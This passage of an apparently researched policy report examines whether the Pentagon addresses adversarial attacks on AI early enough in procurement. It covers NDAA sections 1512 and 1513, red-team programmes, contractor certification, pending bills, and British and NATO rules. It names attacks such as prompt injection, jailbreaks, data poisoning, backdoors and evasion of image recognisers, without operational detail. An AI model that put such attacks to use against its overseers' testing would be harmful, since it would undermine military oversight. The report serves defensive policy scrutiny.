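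It has become harder for outsiders to check any of this. By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress replied that the law requires an unclassified version and asked for the reports to be restored. The official's worry is reasonable where a report describes an attack that worked. But the office could publish how many AI systems red teams had attacked, and with what level of access, without helping an enemy much.

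## Do armed forces deal with defence early enough when they buy AI?

American reviewers have complained about late attention to AI security since at least 2021. In March of that year the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body created by Congress, found in its final report that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated protecting AI systems as an afterthought. It also found that too little money went into research on such protection. The commission recommended that agencies adopt a framework for assessing how opponents could attack their AI and how to defend it. It also called for dedicated red teams, which agencies could share because few people had the skills.

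These were expert judgements about the government as a whole. The commission did not sample programmes and count how many had planned a defence before choosing a supplier.

In June 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that many parts of the Pentagon were already acquiring AI, but the department had issued no common guidance on how to do it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write some and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each write their own, and the Pentagon agreed. Without it, buyers had no shared checklist to remind them of things like the right to retrain a supplier's model. The guidance was meant to cover buying AI in general, so its absence does not show that any programme ignored attacks.

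The government has since followed some of this advice, but slowly. The first known contract for SABER, DARPA's red-team programme, dates from February 2026, almost five years after the commission reported. NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides part of the framework the commission wanted. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a basis in law. The act for fiscal 2026 required the centre to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states.

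GAO's main recommendation had probably not been fully carried out by the end of 2025. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the fiscal 2026 act orders department-wide guidelines for evaluating AI models the Pentagon is considering. Congress would have had little reason to order them if good ones already existed.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after that act became law, the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes one of them, the AI strategy, as an order to become an "AI-first" force, experiment quickly with leading commercial models and remove bureaucratic barriers. Its goal is to give the military new models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements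 that do not come from statute.

The strategy openly accepts some risk in exchange for speed. As Kraus quotes it, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the board would go after "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities". He also described responsible AI as including AI "employed securely", so the policy does not dismiss security, but anyone who wants to spend time on it has to justify doing so.

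The board cannot cancel a duty that Congress has written into law, but much of what protects military AI is not in law. For example, the Pentagon's test manual, which requires attacks on AI during live fire testing, is a department rule. If the board's power extends to such rules, a programme in a hurry could ask it to waive the attacks. There is no public record of the board waiving them.

### Thirty days or six months

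According to Courtney, authorising software for a military network takes three to six months or longer. Cutting that to 30 days would shorten a three-month process by two thirds and a six-month process by five sixths.

Slow approval is itself a security problem. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and approval takes six, the force is always about three releases behind and lacks any protection against prompt injection that the supplier has added since. A long wait also does not prove that anyone tested the software hard. Courtney's figure covers the whole authorisation process and does not show how many of those days a red team spent attacking a model.

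Thirty days is long enough for the 72-hour and 15-day checks that Courtney proposes for lower-risk software, but too short for the roughly five weeks of field runs needed to test a drone against six kinds of attack. The 30-day target therefore does little harm if officials apply it to chatbots, but a good deal of harm if it becomes the normal expectation for targeting systems. Even for a chatbot, a month of testing is unlikely to reveal a well-made backdoor, though six months might not either.

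Congress has set a much slower timetable for checking the models already in use. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act gives a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing them, and gives the department until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new leading models many times a year. A military that adopts each one within 30 days could replace the model under assessment several times before January 2028.

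The same section counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven and GenAI.mil easily meet that threshold, but a specialised targeting tool used by 40 analysts would not, even though an enemy might care about it far more. Basumallik and colleagues also object to the threshold for this reason, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess the systems left out.

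### What sections 1512 and 1513 require

Two other sections of the act deal directly with protecting AI. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, so a 180-day deadline fell on 16 June 2026.

| Duty | Section | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cyber security | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to the two armed services committees on how well current practices work | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
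| Update the defence committees on progress with section 1513 | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Write a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires | 1513 | No date |
| Change contract rules so that suppliers have to follow the framework | 1513 | No date |

Section 1512, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the policy to cover security measures throughout a system's life cycle, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. The policy must also deal with threats specific to AI, of which the section names seven: model serialization attacks, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. A serialization attack hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when a computer loads the file.

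The August report had to identify gaps in the Pentagon's defences against such threats. It also had to assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, including models from companies in hostile countries, and set out what further money or legal powers the department needs.

The framework in AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to every contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon. It must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It protects the training data, parameters and evaluation software as well as the finished model. The framework gives priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest rules should give them protection similar to that of national security systems.

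A supplier bound by these rules would have to protect its training data while still collecting it. That makes section 1513 the closest thing in American law to Cardon's request that the Army think about countermeasures during development. Yet the section's main duties have no deadline. The framework must include a timetable for carrying it out, but there is no date by which the framework itself must exist.

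Neither section names evasion. Both lists are open-ended, and section 1512 calls for standards that keep systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which an official could read as covering a truck painted with zebra stripes. But most of the named threats are ones a cyber security office already knows how to look for, such as bad files, leaks and intruders. A policy could address all seven without covering evasion.

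Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. A programme manager can state the delay in weeks, but the Pentagon has only begun to measure how many attacks a defence stops. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, given the January memorandum, and advise Congress to check that it takes risks such as tampering seriously in the comparison.

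### What the Pentagon has delivered

The public record does not appear to show whether the Pentagon met any of the three dated duties. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the June deadline for the section 1513 update had passed but does not say whether Congress received it. In August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still to come.

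Silence means different things for a report and for a policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance the Pentagon delivered the August report is 50% before looking for evidence. If it did, there might be an 80% chance of no public trace, because such reports go to committees and often stay there. If it didn't, there might be a 70% chance of no trace, since committees often chase late papers in private. Finding no trace then leaves the chance of delivery at

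(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 53%

which is almost where it started.

A department-wide policy is harder to hide than a report, because many employees would have to follow it and law firms that advise contractors would write about it. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of existing, and the chance of finding no trace is 30% if it exists and 90% if it does not, then finding no trace lowers the chance that it exists to 25%. The Pentagon may have issued the policy in restricted form or spread it over several documents. Still, finding no trace of the policy is more worrying than finding no trace of the report.

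The Pentagon issued a new software instruction, in force since 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), it treats code written by AI as unverified, and a person has to approve any change the AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test software, which resembles part of Courtney's bill of materials. The instruction also refers to an existing Pentagon guide on managing the cyber risks of AI. But the new rules concern AI as a programmer's tool and do not address whether an enemy could fool a recogniser.

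A month later the Pentagon published standard contract language for a different purpose. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* (2026) reports that the language implements an executive order against "woke AI" and requires suppliers to answer written complaints about a model's output within 15 business days. The White House budget office had set the underlying government-wide policy on 11 December 2025, a week before the defence act became law. The Pentagon therefore took about ten months to turn that policy into ready-to-use contract clauses. No equivalent clauses have appeared under section 1513.

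The comparison is a little unfair, because a security framework is more complicated and the act requires consultation with industry and universities. But it shows that the department can write AI contract terms when it gives them priority. The new clauses may also help with security, since they let officials ask a supplier about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards.

### Contractor certification

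Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework as an extension of existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect the sensitive information they hold. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase on 13 July 2026, less than a month after the section 1513 update was due.

The Pentagon has suspended CMMC Phase II, which was to begin on 10 November 2026 and would have brought in audits by outside assessors. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Plans, Cites Concerns With Compliance 'Burdens'* (2026) reports that officials objected to the cost and bureaucracy. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) lists the requirements that remain in force, including the duty to protect sensitive information and report cyber incidents, and some government-led assessments.

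Contractors now mostly assess themselves. The website of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) describes two levels. Companies at the lower level assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Those that hold more sensitive information assess themselves against 110 requirements every three years and confirm annually that they still comply. The requirements have not become weaker, but a company that has misunderstood one of the 110 will probably misunderstand it again when it assesses itself.

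The suspension could leave AI models more exposed to theft and poisoning, because an outside audit might find that a supplier stores a model's parameters on a poorly protected server or lets too many people edit its training data. It makes no difference to evasion, because CMMC assessors don't test whether, for example, a painted truck can fool a model that analyses camera images.

The CMMC certification scheme may be a sign of how long the AI rules could take. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the scheme began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise. Congress passed that act in December 2019, and the scheme's first phase started almost six years later, in November 2025. At the same pace, AI suppliers would first face section 1513's requirements in late 2031. The new framework could move faster because it extends an existing scheme, though that scheme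 is currently half suspended.

Other parts of the law discourage new contract rules. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, written shortly before the fiscal 2026 act passed, describes a section 866 that required the Pentagon to reduce cyber rules specific to single contracts by 1 June 2026 and to approve new ones centrally. The Pentagon could still add AI rules consistently with this section by writing one set for everyone. Until it does, a programme manager will find it harder to justify adding special protection to one contract.

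### Proposals for reporting and testing

On 29 September 2026, senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) introduced S. 5601, a bill on the security of large AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a mixture of new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill covers a supplier if its Pentagon contracts for AI total at least $100 million and it, or the company whose model it uses, spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years.

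Covered suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and protect their models from theft and tampering. They would submit this information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report incidents such as espionage or sabotage, within 72 hours if the danger to national security is acute. The defence secretary would then have seven days to inform Congress.

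The bill is well timed, since the Pentagon would see the information before it chose a supplier. This is especially useful for commercial language models, because an armed force that buys a finished model is too late to ask for clean training data and can only find out what the supplier did. However, the bill sets no minimum standard, so a company with poor controls could comply by describing them accurately. A small firm that builds a drone's recognition system under a $20 million contract would not have to report at all.

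S. 5601 is in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a better chance of becoming law, and the two chambers started from different proposals on AI for it. The left column below comes from the May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The right column combines a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee with a more detailed one in PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

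| Subject | House subcommittee draft | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A central programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central repository for incident reports |
| Testing | Adversarial testing of models on shared platforms, with a target of 30 days from release to use | Testing rules that apply before AI in weapons enters prototyping, formal development or fielding |
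| Suppliers | Protection for contractors who report problems in good faith | A machine-readable AI bill of materials before award, with updates within 48 hours |
| Responsibility | An official to receive incident reports | A senior official for adversarial AI by 1 March 2027, and a governance structure by 15 January 2028 |

The Senate's testing rules would apply earliest in a weapon's life. If they became law and covered deliberate attacks, a programme would have to consider an opponent before building a prototype. The buyer would receive the bill of materials before signing the contract, while it could still reject a model whose origin nobody can explain.

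The House draft handles incidents better. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, acts outside its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission or could foreseeably have done serious harm. It doesn't require proof that an enemy was responsible. Since it is often impossible to tell an attack from a malfunction at the time, a programme that accepted only confirmed attacks would miss most of the useful cases. Under the House draft, a unit whose drones suddenly miss trucks would report the misses, and analysts could compare them with reports from elsewhere. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes in its repair plan were in place before using the system again.

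*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says that no federal programme comparable to the proposed one exists. It warns that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness becomes reportable. It also considers the protection for contractors weak, because the draft forbids punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". The first concern is plausible, and such reluctance would hinder early testing, which depends on suppliers handing over models before they are finished.

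The House draft's rapid deployment plan is meant to be both fast and secure. New models would reach shared platforms within 30 days of release, with adversarial testing, supply chain checks and a register of each model's version and security status. The plan would have to be consistent with sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act and with existing test rules. But the only measurements it requires are of how long the Pentagon takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model. Congress would receive an annual report on progress towards 30 days but no figure for how many attacks the models resisted, so officials will tend to focus on meeting the 30-day target.

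The final text is not settled, and negotiators could still keep, change or drop the provisions on incidents and testing. Williams (2026) reported on 23 July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212. That version may differ from the May draft. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill on 14 July over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were working on a joint version. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports.

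### British and NATO requirements

Britain's rules apply earlier in a programme than most American ones. The Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive turns principles the ministry adopted in 2022 into duties for the teams that plan, build, test and operate AI. One of those principles is reliability, which includes security. British teams should therefore consider attacks when they plan a system and write its requirements, before they have a trained model to test.

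NATO adopted its AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Its principle of reliability calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life cycle. Under the 2021 version, members should also protect their AI from manipulation and sabotage, and develop security certification with threat analysis and audits that "stress-test" a system. The 2024 revision added plans for a network of test centres.

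| Document | When it calls for defence against attack | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test manual | Mainly at testing; optional for the model alone, required in live fire tests | Binding on the programmes it covers, which exclude generative AI |
| Section 1512 | Throughout the life cycle | Binding on the Pentagon, which has to write the policy |
| Section 1513 | From development, through the supplier's contract | Has no effect on suppliers until the contract rules change |
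| JSP 936 | From planning and requirements | Mandatory within the British ministry |
| NATO strategy | Throughout the life cycle, with no stage singled out | A political commitment that members carry out themselves |

Britain's written policy comes closest to what Cardon asked for. However, the directive focuses more on duties than on the test results a system must achieve, and there are no public figures on how many British programmes follow it or what their tests have found. NATO's strategy has a less direct effect on procurement because its members buy most of their own weapons. An alliance-wide promise to certify AI affects a drone only once a national procurement office writes it into a contract.

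Britain and its allies face the same problem as the Pentagon with commercial models. JSP 936 can require a team to think about poisoned data from the first day of its project, but if the team chooses an American language model, its developer may have finished training it a year earlier.

### Evidence of lateness and lack of evidence

The best evidence that the Pentagon deals with attack too late is that it gave much of its workforce access to language models before it had finished deciding how to test and protect them. Kraus notes that Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, the platform that provides the models, in December 2025. When it opened, the Pentagon's test manual excluded generative AI, and the department-wide security policy was not due for another six months.

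The gap is longer for image recognition. Project Maven began in 2017, but the test manual took effect only in December 2024. Individual programme offices may have tested their own systems years before this department-wide rule, as DARPA's engineers did when they let Marines try to sneak past a robot. But Bastian, the officer who runs SABER, said in 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. He had a programme to promote, but his account fits the dates.

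Much else that looks like neglect is only a lack of public information. The fiscal 2026 act also created a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed as of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up. They say this is not necessarily a cause for concern, because the Pentagon has no duty to announce the committee. The same caution applies to the June update, the August report and the results of any secret red-team exercise. An armed force that had found and fixed a serious weakness in its targeting software would have good reason not to disclose it.

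The secrecy would also hide a programme that had never tested its system at all. Two dates for each major AI system would help to settle the matter: when a red team first attacked it and when the first unit received it. Publishing how often the attack came first would reveal no weakness in any particular system. None of the proposals before Congress would require that figure. The House draft's annual report would come closest, because it would include an unclassified count of incidents and vulnerabilities, but it would mostly record problems found after the Pentagon had bought the system.
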